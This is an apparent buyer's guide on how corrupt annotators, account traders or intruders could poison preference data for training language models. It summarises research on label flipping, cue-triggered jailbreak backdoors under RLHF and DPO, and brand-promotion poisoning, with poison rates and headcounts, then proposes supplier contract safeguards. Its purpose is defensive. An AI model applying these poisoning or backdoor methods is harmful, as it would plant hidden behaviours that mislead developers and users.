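In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied an attacker with a narrower goal, which is to make the reward model promote or demote particular outcomes. The attacker can flip a limited number of labels, as a hired or bribed annotator might. In a safety task with LLaMA-7B, flipping 0.3% of the labels succeeded almost every time, and the effect carried over to language models trained with the poisoned reward model. In simulated robot control, video games and product recommendation, many attacks had to flip between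 1% and 10% of the labels for similar success, and the best way to choose which labels to flip varied by task.

The 0.3% figure is close to the estimate for the example project, in which just over 400 false labels, or 0.4%, reversed a preference about one company's product. Neither figure shows that 0.3% of labels would spoil a model in general, because in both cases the attacker uses every flip on a small target.

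### How much the choice of items matters

A few bad items can do more general harm if they create a backdoor, because the honest data contains almost nothing about the cue that triggers it. Rando and Tramèr's *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2024) describes a backdoor that made a model trained with RLHF give harmful answers on any subject when a secret cue appeared in the prompt. The attacker both added the cue to prompts and flipped the labels.

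Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, ran the same kind of attack on DPO. They report that harmful behaviour appeared with as little as 0.5% of the data poisoned under DPO, but needed at least 4% under RLHF with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for language models. They used three models of 7 billion parameters and 42,537 preference pairs about harmlessness, so 0.5% was about 212 pairs.

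The comparison is less simple than the two percentages suggest, since the 0.5% consisted of carefully chosen pairs. GPT-4 rated the poisoned models' answers to 200 test prompts for harmfulness, from 1 to 5. These are the ratings for Llama 2 after five passes through the data, with the cue present:

| Share of pairs poisoned | Pairs picked at random | Pairs picked for their influence |
|---|---|---|
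| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 |

At 0.5%, random picking did no more than it did at 0.1%. It needed 4% to match what chosen pairs achieved at 0.5%, about eight times the share. The random column also falls as the share rises from 4% to 5%, so differences of half a point may be noise. On these figures, DPO with random picking was about as hard to poison as PPO, but an attacker could gain much more by choosing the pairs under DPO. Rando and Tramèr had found that choosing the pairs with the largest reward gap did not help under PPO.

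An attacker would need to know a lot to choose the most influential pairs. Pathmanathan and colleagues found them by training a model on the clean data and using it to rank every pair by influence. The ranking depended on the model. Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of their top 0.5% of pairs, and Llama 2's most influential pairs had almost no overlap with either model's. An attacker who did not know which model the developer would train could easily pick the wrong pairs.

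The cue mattered even more than the choice of which labels to flip. Without a cue, the team could only try to make the model more harmful in general by flipping labels. In tests on Mistral, flipping 25% of the labels, chosen for influence, had the same effect as flipping 50% at random. This result is more relevant to an annotator who cannot add a cue and wants to damage the model's safety overall, and no small group of annotators could flip that many labels.

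### Experiments that add or rewrite items

Annotators who write prompts or answers can attack a model in ways that annotators who only rank cannot. Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Venom*, tested an attacker who adds whole preference pairs to a public dataset to make a model praise or disparage a named target. Their six targets included Coca Cola, Pfizer and refugees. Another AI model wrote the poisoned answers, which closely resembled the originals apart from mentioning the target.

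The team added 3,500 pairs to one dataset of 349,000 (1%) and 2,000 pairs to another of 44,000 (4.6%). They trained an 11-billion-parameter language model with a simpler method than PPO. In each of three rounds, the language model wrote 32 answers to each prompt, the reward model picked the best one, and the language model trained on those answers.

The attack worked for 18 of the 24 combinations of target, sentiment and dataset, meaning that the intended mentions kept increasing and reached at least 10% of answers. In ten of the twelve cases with positive sentiment, the model mentioned the target approvingly in at least 95% of its answers. Negative sentiment was harder to plant, and in five cases it appeared in fewer than about 3% of answers. The reward models' accuracy on clean pairs stayed at about 72% to 73%, the same as without poison, so ordinary test scores would not have revealed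 the attack. Users would probably have noticed a model that brought up a soft drink in every answer.

Much of this success depended on using the poisoned answers twice, to train the reward model and as examples for the language model to imitate. The team estimated that an attacker who could corrupt only the reward model would probably succeed only if the clean language model already mentioned the target in more than 5.3% of its answers, because a reward model can only score answers that the language model writes. Annotators who only rank answers would therefore struggle to promote an obscure brand, but could more easily affect how a model describes things it already mentions often.

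Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison in *POISONBENCH*, covering 22 models with up to 32 billion parameters, mostly trained with DPO. In one attack, they rewrote the preferred answers in 3% of pairs to mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration, and added a cue to the prompts. With the cue present, the average increase in mentions ranged from under 1 percentage point in one model to over 80 in another. Without the cue, most models behaved almost exactly like clean ones.

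No simple rule predicted which models were vulnerable. Among the Llama 2 models, the 7-billion-parameter version was far more vulnerable on average than the 13-billion one, while among the Qwen 2.5 models, the 14- and 32-billion versions were the most vulnerable. Vulnerability also varied by target within a single model. Llama 2 7B barely picked up the Tesla target (4 points) but almost always mentioned Trump (96 points). A buyer who learns that one model resisted an attack can't assume that another model would, or that the same model would resist an attack with a different target.

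Fu and colleagues also found a log-linear relationship between the poison rate and the size of the effect, meaning that the two form a straight line when one is plotted on a logarithmic scale. They concluded that even a small amount of poisoned data can change behaviour a lot. A buyer cannot use this finding to set a safe poison rate. The backdoor sometimes also responded to cues that were not in the poisoned data, so testing only the original cue could miss part of the damage.

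### Does a larger dataset dilute the poison?

Work since late 2025 has focused on how few corrupted items an attacker needs in principle. In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) studied an annotator who can change only the label, which they call arguably the most realistic attacker. They showed that an attacker who has a set of label flips that works can often replace it with a smaller set that has almost the same effect on the reward model.

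Each flipped label shifts the reward model in a direction that depends on how the two answers differ, and what the model learns depends on the sum of these shifts. In a large dataset, many different sets of flips add up to the same sum, so the attacker can look for the one with the fewest flips. In tests on synthetic data, this reduced the number of flips needed once there were about five times as many pairs as features that the reward model uses to judge an answer. The example project is well past this point, since its 100,000 pairs are about 24 times the 4,096 features of a model such as Llama 2 7B.

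On real data, Kusaka and colleagues only modestly reduced the number of flipped labels. Starting from the 5% that RankPoison flips, they cut the number by 8% to 13% on a dataset of 73,907 pairs and by 20% to 30% on one of 160,800, but found no reduction on one of 3,820. On the largest dataset, the attack with fewer flips also had a weaker effect, and for one model the increase in answer length fell by half. At best, then, an attacker who needed the labels of ten annotators would need those of about seven. The method also requires the attacker to see all the labels and be able to flip any of them, which few annotators could do.

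Yang and colleagues approached the problem from the other end and calculated how many flips an attacker cannot do without. In their simple models, the number of flips must be at least

G / (2β)

where G is the size of the gradient that the honest data would exert if the model were already the one the attacker wants, and β is a DPO setting that scales how strongly each comparison pulls. The features are bounded, so one flip can never shift the gradient by more than 2β, and the attacker needs enough flips to cancel G. Since G adds up contributions from every pair, doubling a dataset with more pairs of the same kind would roughly double it. For a change that contradicts the honest labels, the attacker therefore needs about the same share of the data however large it is.

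Their experiments do not test this bound at a realistic scale. They used at most 401 real pairs, and each test began with a known set of seven or ten flips whose effect the algorithm tried to reproduce. The results show that the algorithm can find an efficient set when one exists, but not how many flips a harmful goal would need in a project like the example.

The same paper summarises a theoretical result by Nika and colleagues (2025) that an attacker who adds poisoned pairs to a fixed dataset must add a number proportional to the size of the original data to mislead training. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly and colleagues, 2025) appears to conflict with this, since it found that the number of items needed to plant a backdoor hardly changed as the amount of clean data grew.

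The two findings probably concern attacks with different goals. An attacker who wants to reverse a common preference has to overcome the honest labels that support it, and a larger dataset contains more of them. A backdoor relies on a cue that honest data almost never contains, so adding honest data does little to counteract it. Souly and colleagues also worked mainly with pretraining documents, which are used before anyone ranks the model's answers, so their result may not carry over to preference labels.

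The DPO backdoor experiment used 212 bad pairs, or 0.5% of its data. The same share of the example project's data would be 500 pairs. But if the attack depends on the number of bad pairs rather than their share, 212 would still be enough, which is less than half of one annotator's quota. A buyer worried about backdoors should plan for the smaller number, since ordering more data may not dilute the attack.

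### From poison rates to annotators

If each corrupt annotator corrupts all 500 of their labels, a published rate can be converted directly into a number of people. In the example project, 0.5% is 500 pairs, or one annotator's whole output, and 4% is 4,000 pairs, or the output of eight annotators. The table applies the same conversion to the other experiments and lists what an annotator who ranks assigned pairs would lack.

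| Experiment | Share of data | Pairs in the example project | Annotators, at 500 each | What an annotator who only ranks assigned pairs lacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, narrow target | 0.3% | 300 | One, using part of their quota | Choice of pairs |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues, DPO with a cue | 0.5% | 500 | One | Choice of pairs, control of prompts |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues, brand or topic | 1% to 4.6% | 1,000 to 4,600 | Two to ten | Ability to write answers |
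| Fu and colleagues, mentions after a cue | 3% | 3,000 | Six | Control of prompts and answers |
| Rando and Tramèr, PPO with a cue | At least 4% | 4,000 | Eight | Control of prompts |
| Wang and colleagues, longer answers | 5% | 5,000 | Ten | View of the whole dataset |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues, no cue, random pairs | 50% | 50,000 | One hundred | Nothing |

The headcounts are too low when pairs are assigned to annotators at random, because many of the pairs each annotator receives are useless for the attack. Suppose the 300 most useful pairs for a narrow attack are scattered at random among the 200 annotators. About 156 people would receive at least one, and an attacker who needed exactly those pairs would have to recruit all of them. Other pairs may serve nearly as well, so the attacker would need fewer people than that, but still far more than one.

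The same reasoning applies to the 0.5% result for DPO. The 500 most influential pairs would also be scattered among the annotators, and one annotator would hold two or three of them. If that person falsified a whole quota, the result would look like the table's random column at 0.5%, where the backdoor had no visible effect. The attack would probably be weaker still, because an annotator who only ranks cannot add the cue to the prompts.

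A better estimate divides the number of false labels needed by the number of useful pairs each annotator receives. An annotator trying to make answers longer can usefully falsify only the pairs in which the shorter answer should win. If those are half of the pairs, each annotator can supply 250 false labels, and 5,000 false labels take twenty annotators instead of ten. The same calculation gave the estimate of roughly ninety people needed to reverse the product preference.

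An attacker who cannot add a cue could use one that occurs naturally. Wang and colleagues also poisoned a model to give longer answers to questions that began with a common word. It gave longer answers than the clean model to 70% of these questions and to 54% of others. Fewer than a quarter of the prompts in their data began this way. At that rate, an annotator in the example project would receive fewer than 125 such pairs. Flipping 5% of the whole dataset this way would take more than forty annotators, even if every such pair were worth flipping.

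Other people in the pipeline come much closer to the attackers in these experiments:

- An engineer with the merged file can see and change every label, as RankPoison could, so the low published rates apply to that person almost directly.
- A reviewer who checks twenty annotators sees 10,000 pairs and can pick the most useful 500 of those, which should do more than 500 random flips but less than the best 500 in the whole project.
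- An annotator who writes both prompts and answers can plant a cue or a brand name. Two such writers could supply 1% of the example project, the lower of the two rates in *Best-of-Venom*.

The experiments probably overstate the danger in one way, because the researchers trained directly on the corrupted labels, whereas a real supplier may catch some of them first. The researchers did test a few defences during training, but these mostly failed. The experiments might also understate the danger, because the attackers had fixed goals and the training runs were short. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that the effect usually grew with more passes through the data and when training let the model drift further from its starting point. The developer sets both, so the same bad labels could do more harm in one company's training run than in another's.

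Reversing a preference that honest labels support usually takes fewer false labels when fewer pairs cover the subject, so the smallest subject that matters is the main concern. Suppose only 50 of the 100,000 pairs concern a particular medicine, and honest annotators prefer the more cautious answer in 30 of them. If the reward model learned about the medicine from those pairs alone, six false labels would reverse the preference, a poison rate of 0.006%. In practice, reversal would be harder because the model would also learn from pairs about other medicines. Under random assignment, the six labels would probably belong to six different people. If a specialist team of four labelled everything about medicines, each member would label about twelve of the 50 pairs, and one member could supply all six false labels.

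## Choosing a labelling supplier and checking who does the work

The harm estimates so far assume that 200 different people label the example project, that each sees only their assigned pairs, and that all of them follow the developer's instructions. A buyer has to write these conditions into the contract and then check that they hold, because any of them can fail without making the finished labels look unusual.

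### Own staff, a managed supplier or an open platform

A developer can have its own staff label the data, pay a managed supplier, or post the work on an open platform. Staff usually work in the developer's own tools and answer to it directly. A managed supplier recruits, trains and supervises the annotators and is responsible for the result. On an open platform, people sign themselves up, and the developer has to design its own tests and reject poor work.

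Managed suppliers often recruit through open platforms. Scale AI sells managed projects to developers but finds many of its annotators through Outlier, where people apply online. A buyer can therefore contract with one accountable company and still receive work from people nobody there has met.

Cost depends mostly on who the annotators are and where they live. Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026) summarises an essay by the Yale researcher Julián Posada, who found Outlier advertising maximum hourly rates of $180 for doctors in the United States, $12.50 for work in Swahili in Tanzania and $7.50 for work in Tagalog in the Philippines. Actual pay may be lower.

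Clients pay the supplier's share on top of the annotators' pay. According to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿*, which relays reporting by The Information, the supplier Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors. Its clients therefore pay about $1.50 for every dollar a contractor receives.

At five minutes a pair, each annotator in the example project would work for about 42 hours. If they earned $20 an hour, their pay would total about $167,000, and a supplier with Mercor's ratio would charge about $250,000. The extra $83,000 would have to cover the software, the supplier's profit, and recruiting, checking and supervising 200 people. Few developers could do all of this more cheaply themselves for a job that lasts about a week.

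For a small subject with high stakes, a developer can afford to hire labellers directly, meet them and keep the pairs away from the supplier. The 50 medicine pairs in the earlier example would take a doctor about four hours, which costs $750 at Outlier's top advertised rate, and a second doctor labelling them independently would cost the same. The two doctors would then control everything the model learns from pairs about that medicine, so the developer should vet them as carefully as it would vet an engineer with access to the final file.

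For most other expert work, a developer needs a supplier's pool of specialists, whose size is hard to judge from outside. Mercor (2026) refers to its "nearly five million experts", while a lawsuit described by Infobae cites the company's own figure of more than 30,000. The larger number probably includes people who registered but never worked. A buyer should ask how many people have passed the supplier's checks and recently done similar tasks.

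The options also differ in what a developer can find out after something goes wrong. A developer can question its own staff about a label, but a managed supplier has to disclose only what the contract requires, and on an open platform the developer may have only an account name. Open platforms are therefore best kept for work where a wrong answer is easy to spot and does little harm.

### The trade in accounts

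A contract can forbid the supplier from passing work to another company without the developer's written consent, and can require it to name every company, site and country involved. It also has to cover individual annotators who pass their work to someone else. *Scams and Shadow Workers*, an investigation by AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated systems, describes a black market in accounts on Outlier and similar platforms such as CrowdGen and Prolific.

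The market in Outlier accounts exists because Outlier pays according to the country where an account is registered. Someone in a low-wage country can buy a European or American account outright, or do the work on an account that its owner keeps and split the pay with the owner. People in this market call the person who does the work a tasker.

To open an account, an applicant only has to give a name, address and phone number, confirm the number by text message, and submit identity and tax documents. AlgorithmWatch's reporters posed as "Bartolome", a Spanish resident, in a WhatsApp group of about 1,000 members. "Felix", who had a Kenyan phone number, asked for Bartolome's details and began opening an Outlier account in Bartolome's name. To appear to be in Spain, Felix used a residential proxy, which routes traffic through a home internet connection and is harder to detect than an ordinary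 VPN. Outlier texted Bartolome's phone and then asked for his photo ID, at which point the reporters stopped.

Felix claimed to get ten accounts a day ready for work, but the reporters didn't upload an ID, so they never tested his method. When they tried to buy an existing account, they paid the seller $100 in two instalments, and he demanded another $50 and gave them nothing. Some offers are clearly scams aimed at people who want to cheat, so the number of advertisements is a poor guide to how many working accounts are sold.

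The taskers provide better evidence. The reporters advertised for people to work on an Outlier account for 40% of its earnings, and six people in Kenya replied. "Victor" showed them a Canadian account that he said he had used the week before. Its owner gave him 50%. "Jonathan" sent images with dates, project names and the address of the Italian proxy he used.

AlgorithmWatch suggests that so many taskers are Kenyan because Remotasks, Outlier's sister platform, employed many people there until it left in March 2024. Scale attributed that closure and others to stronger security protocols, according to Infobae. When a supplier shuts out a whole country for security reasons, experienced annotators there have a motive to work through somebody else's account.

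Traded accounts can still produce good labels. Victor said he avoided suspension by submitting good work, and a Kenyan mathematician may solve problems on an Italian account as well as an Italian would. But a developer that wanted to know which answers Italians find polite would get a Kenyan's guess at what Italians think. If the labels later turned out to be wrong, the developer's records would name someone who had never seen the task.

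People who manage many accounts are a much greater risk. "Mugo" told the reporters that he ran a team of taskers and that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts as fraudulent. His figure is unverified, and Outlier evidently caught those accounts, but 40 accounts would produce 20% of the labels in the example project. Under random assignment, reversing the product preference took roughly ninety people, too many to keep the scheme secret easily. Three people with 40 accounts each could supply the same labels. A buyer should therefore count the people behind the accounts before relying on the size of a workforce.

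### What an identity check can establish

Checking an ID when an account opens shows at most that its owner took part in opening it, not who does the work a week later. Suppliers can ask for a short video of the annotator's face at unpredictable times and compare it with the ID. This should catch someone who bought the account from a stranger, unless they can fake the video. It is much weaker against a shared account, because an owner who receives half the pay has a strong reason to appear on camera. The check therefore has to interrupt the work without notice and allow only a few minutes for a reply.

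Other signs don't depend on faces. A manager like Mugo may run several accounts on one device or have them paid into one digital wallet. If he gives several taskers the same advice, their labels may contain the same mistakes. Location alone is a poor sign because a residential proxy disguises it.

AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier whether it could be certain that the people who signed up were the ones doing the tasks. The company didn't answer directly, but said that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it uses "real-time behavioral signals and fraud detection". An American student in Germany who works for Outlier told the reporters that the company had begun banning significantly more people. A developer about to sign a large contract can press harder for an answer than a reporter can, and should ask how many accounts the supplier closed for sharing in the past year and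 how it found them.

### Instructions and access to the work

In June 2025 Business Insider found that Scale AI had run projects for Google, Meta and xAI in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open and, in some cases, edit. TechRepublic reports that Business Insider reviewed 85 documents containing thousands of pages. They included at least seven confidential manuals about weaknesses in Google's Bard chatbot, audio clips for training Meta's voice systems and 700 prompts from an xAI project.

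Public editing rights would have given an outsider more influence over the labels than a bribed annotator has, although Business Insider reported no case of an outsider changing an instruction. Suppose annotators in the example project find one pair in five too close to judge, and choose the longer answer in half of those cases. If someone added a line to the guidelines telling them to choose the longer answer when in doubt, they would do so for all 20,000 of these pairs, and about 10,000 labels would change. That is 10% of the project, twice the share that Wang and colleagues flipped to make a model more verbose.

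None of the 200 annotators would have done anything wrong. They would agree with one another more than before, so comparing their labels would make the data look better. Even an annotator who noticed the new line would probably assume the client had asked for it, since clients often revise their guidelines.

The documents could also have helped someone who wanted to bribe a labeller. Project nicknames make it hard to discover who labels for which developer, but some of the files still carried Google's branding. The spreadsheets that marked some contractors as cheating also gave their private email addresses. An attacker could have used the branding and the spreadsheets to choose whom to approach. Scale told Business Insider that it was investigating and had stopped anyone from publicly sharing documents from its systems.

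It is safest for the developer to keep the only master copy of the instructions and give annotators read-only access. Two people should approve every change, and the labelling software should store the version number of the instructions with each label. If someone adds an unauthorised line, the developer can then find the labels made under that version without having to suspect every label in the project.

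The strongest poisoning attacks depended on choosing which pairs to corrupt, so annotators should receive pairs at random and should not be able to search or browse the rest. Reviewers need the same limits, because someone who can look up every pair about one product could overrule the labels on just those pairs. Everyone's access should end when their assignment does.

### When someone breaks into the supplier

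Strict rules for annotators offer little protection if an outsider can enter the supplier's systems. This happened in March 2026 to Mercor, whose customers include OpenAI and Anthropic. Hackers had planted malicious code in LiteLLM, an open-source tool that developers use to connect applications to AI services. The code stole passwords and other credentials from systems that installed it, according to Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. Mercor told Nolan that it was one of thousands of companies affected.

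Mercor has confirmed part of what followed. Its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to affected experts, says that the intruder had access to some of the company's systems from 24 to 30 March and downloaded personal information. In a public update on the same day, 25 June, Mercor said that "only a very limited subset" of its experts had sensitive information affected. It gave no number, and even 1% of five million people would be 50,000. Mercor also said the breach had very little effect on customer information, because many customers work on their own platforms.

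The larger claims come from Lapsus$, an extortion gang that said it had taken as much as four terabytes of data and published samples that appeared to include internal messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Hausfeld's *Mercor Data Breach*, a law firm's page about a lawsuit over the breach, lists about 211 gigabytes of candidate records, 3 terabytes of video and identity documents, and 939 gigabytes of source code and internal data, or about 4.15 terabytes in total. The complaint took its figures from public reports, so it probably itemises the gang's claim rather than independently confirming it.

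Kannegieter reports in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* that the stolen data was allegedly on sale for $1 million to any number of buyers, while Mercor was paying its contractors more than $1.5 million a day. He adds that outsiders don't know how much of it was annotated data. If it included rubrics and expert answers, a competitor could have bought months of work for less than Mercor paid its contractors in a day.

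Theft does not corrupt labels, however. In its two statements, Mercor described data that the intruder accessed and downloaded but did not mention any altered labels or instructions. Credentials that allow someone to read a project may also allow them to change it, so a developer whose supplier has been hacked should ask for evidence of both what the intruder read and whether they changed anything. It should also compare the delivered labels with copies it made before the intrusion. Developers whose annotators worked in the developers' own tools could do this without Mercor's records.

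Meta paused its work with Mercor within days and later ended it, according to Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. Mercor said in June that "all frontier labs" had increased their work with it, which is hard to reconcile with Meta's departure unless Mercor left Meta out of that group. Despite the breach, Mercor was in talks in July to double its valuation to $20 billion, according to Dina (2026) in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, and its revenue in the first half of 2026 was 70% higher than a year earlier. A buyer therefore can't assume that the fear of losing customers after a breach will make suppliers secure their systems.

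After the breach, Mercor audited the outside software it depends on, began changing its credentials regularly, tightened its network controls and added round-the-clock monitoring. A buyer can ask a supplier for all of these before signing. Changing credentials regularly is especially relevant because it limits how long a stolen password remains useful.

### What identity checks cost

Better identity checks usually involve collecting more data about annotators, and one such system now faces a legal challenge in Europe. According to The Standard's *Data rights group takes aim at AI platform Scale*, the privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI over Outlier on 27 October 2026, two in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands. The complaints rely mainly on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law.

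According to The Straits Times' *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance*, the complaints allege that up to 19 trackers record workers' keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. The research collective DiPLab found that the recordings could be turned into a video replay of the whole session. Workers also have to send ID documents and face videos to the verification company Persona, repeatedly and, the complaints say, without explanation. Four workers who asked Outlier for copies of their data allegedly received no reply. Clubic's *L'américain Scale AI est accusé de surveiller les contractuels français* adds that noyb found trackers from TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook on the platform, and that Persona may collect location and credit data.

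Scale called the claims "unfounded and inaccurate". According to The Straits Times' *Scale AI rejects claims it illegally surveils AI-training workers*, the company said it tells workers about its practices and gets their consent, and uses standard tools to verify identities, prevent fraud and protect confidential projects. Some projects use a separate tool, which workers have to switch on themselves, to record time and screen activity. Scale also said it does not sell workers' personal data. Regulators in the four countries now have to decide whether the complaints are justified.

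The disputed practices differ greatly in their value to a buyer. Face checks can reveal that a different person is using an account, and typing patterns can show that someone pastes in long answers. Trackers from social networks would not improve label quality. Volný's *Trénují umělou inteligenci, ale někdo sleduje i je* (2026) cautions that sending data to these companies does not prove that they use it for advertising, but a supplier would struggle to justify the trackers as protection against fraud.

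Screen recording can help catch annotators who use chatbots, but it intrudes more on their privacy. Volný reports that Outlier's August 2026 terms allow a screenshot about once a minute on selected projects, and sometimes video. According to the terms, the recordings may include private messages and information about other people. Annotators who work on their own computers may accept this only because they need the money, so their consent is a weak justification for the recording.

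Storing identity data creates its own security problem. Outlier's privacy policy allows it to keep verification data for up to two years after a person last uses the service, or longer if the law requires it. Biometric Update's *AI company's breached biometrics, ID document images make deepfake fraud easier* reports that the Mercor breach appears to have included ID documents and recordings of faces and voices, though Mercor has not publicly confirmed that the intruder took biometric data. The article quotes Ben Colman as saying that Mercor had given criminals the means to impersonate countless people, but he runs a company that sells deepfake detection and so has a commercial reason to be alarmed.

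A supplier that loses its identity records makes it easier to cheat other suppliers' checks too. Felix needed a Spanish resident's phone number and photo ID to open an account, and a thief with someone's ID and a video of their face has most of what a platform requires.

A supplier can reduce this danger by keeping less data. The verification company can compare the face with the ID, report whether they match and delete the images, so that the supplier stores only the result and the date. The developer doesn't need the images. If the developer dictates how the supplier monitors people, it may also share legal responsibility for the monitoring under the GDPR, so it should ask for the least intrusive check that confirms who is doing the work.

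### Rival clients and new owners

Most large suppliers work for several competing developers. AI model companies provided about 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to the financial document that The Information obtained. The same expert could write a rubric for one developer in May and a similar one for its rival in June.

A supplier's client list can change during a contract. Osawa reports in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* that Mercor plans to open an office in Asia and hopes to win Chinese AI developers as clients. Куликова describes in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* how the founders of Micro1 and Scale AI criticised Mercor for selling training data to Chinese customers. Mercor's chief executive denied helping anyone to copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. Micro1 competes with Mercor, so its founder has a commercial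 reason to complain. The dispute is still a good reason to state in writing who owns the prompts, answers and rubrics, and to forbid the supplier from reusing them.

A supplier's ownership can also change during a project, and a competitor could then part-own the company holding the developer's unreleased prompts. Several long-standing clients besides Google left Scale AI after the Meta deal, according to Mint's *Scale AI layoffs*. A contract can require notice before such a sale, let the developer leave without penalty, and make the supplier return the data and delete its copies.

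### Records and audits

A provenance record is useful only if it covers every step and nobody can change it secretly. For each pair, it should contain the annotator's code number, the time, the version of the instructions, the original label, and every later change with the code number of the person who made it. The supplier can keep the list matching code numbers to names, as long as the developer can ask for a name during an investigation.

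Outsiders could edit some of Scale's public files. If these included its list of suspected cheats, someone could have added an honest annotator to the list or removed a dishonest one. Scale would then have had no reliable record of whom it had dismissed or why.

The developer should receive the record with each day's labels, not at the end of the project. The supplier can attach a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the record that changes if anyone alters it. A matching hash shows that the record is the one the supplier sent that day, but not that the annotators labelled honestly or that the person working under a code number was the one on the ID.

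An audit has to check whether account holders do the labelling themselves, and it can be quite simple. The developer picks annotators at random from the record and calls them by video to ask about pairs they labelled that day. The owner of a rented account could pass a face check but would struggle to explain someone else's judgement.

Random calls can reveal a trade like the one in Kenya, but they are a poor way to find a single corrupt annotator. In the example project, if the wrong people held 40 of the 200 accounts, calls to 20 randomly chosen annotators would miss all 40 only about 1% of the time. If the wrong people held only two accounts, the calls would miss both about 81% of the time. The supplier should not choose whom the developer calls or learn the names in advance.

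### What official documents ask for

Few official documents deal directly with labelling contracts. A 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) classifies poisoning attacks partly by what the attacker controls, and separates control over labels from control over the data itself. Buyers can use it to describe a threat precisely, but it is a voluntary reference and doesn't set out terms for suppliers.

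In May 2025 the US agencies CISA, the NSA and the FBI, with partners in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, published more practical guidance on AI data security. It recommends tracking where data comes from, using hashes to detect changes, signing revisions digitally and recording changes in a log that people can add to but not edit. This guidance too is voluntary, so a developer that wants its supplier to follow the recommendations has to write them into the contract.

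Articles 10 and 15 of the EU's AI Act apply only to systems it classes as high-risk, such as AI for hiring. Article 10 requires providers to manage their training data properly, including its annotation and labelling. Article 15 requires, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate that data. Once these duties apply, a provider will find it hard to show that it has met them if its supplier can't say who wrote the labels.

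China's standard GB/T 45674-2025, which took effect in November 2025, sets security requirements for labelling generative AI training data. It covers the tools, the labelling rules, the annotators and the checking of their work, and buyers anywhere should raise roughly the same points with a supplier. The "T" in its code means it is a recommended standard, so companies don't automatically have to follow it.

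### A contract checklist

The clauses below give little protection unless the developer uses them. If a supplier refuses same-day calls to annotators or won't hand over its record of changes, the developer has to rely on the supplier's word about who did the work.

| Subject | What the contract should require | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Subcontracting | A list of every company, site and country involved; written consent before adding one; a ban on lending or sharing accounts | Work passing to people the developer doesn't know |
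| Identity | An ID check at sign-up, then unannounced face checks; a report of every account closed for sharing | Bought, rented and multiple accounts |
| Personal data | Stored results in place of images, a short deletion deadline, no advertising trackers, a clear explanation to annotators | Stolen IDs, privacy complaints |
| Access to items | Random assignment, no searching or browsing, permissions that end with the assignment | Attackers choosing which pairs to corrupt |
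| Instructions | One master copy held by the developer, two approvals for each change, a version number stored with every label | An edit that misleads honest annotators |
| Systems | Work in the developer's own tools where possible; otherwise independent security tests and regular changes of credentials | A break-in at the supplier |
| Provenance record | Daily delivery with the labels, including original labels and all corrections, with a hash for each file | Corrections that nobody can trace |
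| Audit | Same-day video calls to annotators chosen by the developer, and access to logs, including those of subcontractors | Assurances that nobody has checked |
| Incidents | Notice within a fixed number of hours, with evidence on whether anyone could have changed labels as well as copied them | Late or partial disclosure |
| Other clients and ownership | No reuse of prompts, answers or rubrics; notice before a sale; the right to leave and have all copies deleted | Leaks to competitors |
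| Faulty labels | Relabelling by different people at the supplier's expense | Disputes over who pays for repairs |

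## How pay, pressure and treatment affect the labels

Identity checks and access limits do little to make annotators judge carefully or report faults. Unions and some researchers argue that bad working conditions are therefore a security weakness as well as an injustice. Evidence about how conditions affect labels could refute the security claim, but paying people too little to live on may be wrong even if the labels don't change. A buyer who confuses the two claims might neglect annotators whose mistakes are easy to catch, or treat badly paid people as likely saboteurs when most of them work honestly.

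The best test would compare labels from people who do the same task under good and bad conditions. The reports on annotators' conditions describe how people live and work but make no such comparison. A few experiments on crowdwork platforms show how particular conditions affect accuracy.

### Low pay and the price of a bribe

Grace, a former Sama worker in Nairobi whose name Arends changed, earned about $230 a month before tax. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* found that the US workers it surveyed earned a median of $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. Attackers in the Coinbase case allegedly paid $200 per photograph, which is nearly a month's wages for Grace but less than half a week's for the typical US worker surveyed.

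Higher pay for everyone would still be an expensive defence. In the example project, annotators on $20 an hour earn about $830 each. If the bribe they would accept rises in proportion to their pay, doubling everyone's pay raises the cost of reversing the product preference from about $80,000 to $160,000, but costs the buyer another $167,000 before the supplier's share. Doubling only the ten reviewers' pay would cost a twentieth as much if they earn the same as annotators, and it is cheaper to bribe reviewers than annotators.

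Someone who takes a bribe also risks losing future pay from the job. A former Sama worker, called Kamau in Diario de León's *La cara oculta de la IA de Meta*, said the company replaced annual contracts with ones of one or two months from the start of 2026. If a bribed worker on Grace's pay had a one in ten chance of dismissal, the expected loss would be about $280 at the start of a one-year contract, which is more than a $200 bribe, but only $23 at the start of a one-month contract. Annotators have other reasons to be honest, but job security may deter bribery at least as well as a higher hourly rate.

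All this is inference. Nobody has compared the Coinbase support staff who took bribes with better-paid staff who received similar offers.

### What higher pay buys

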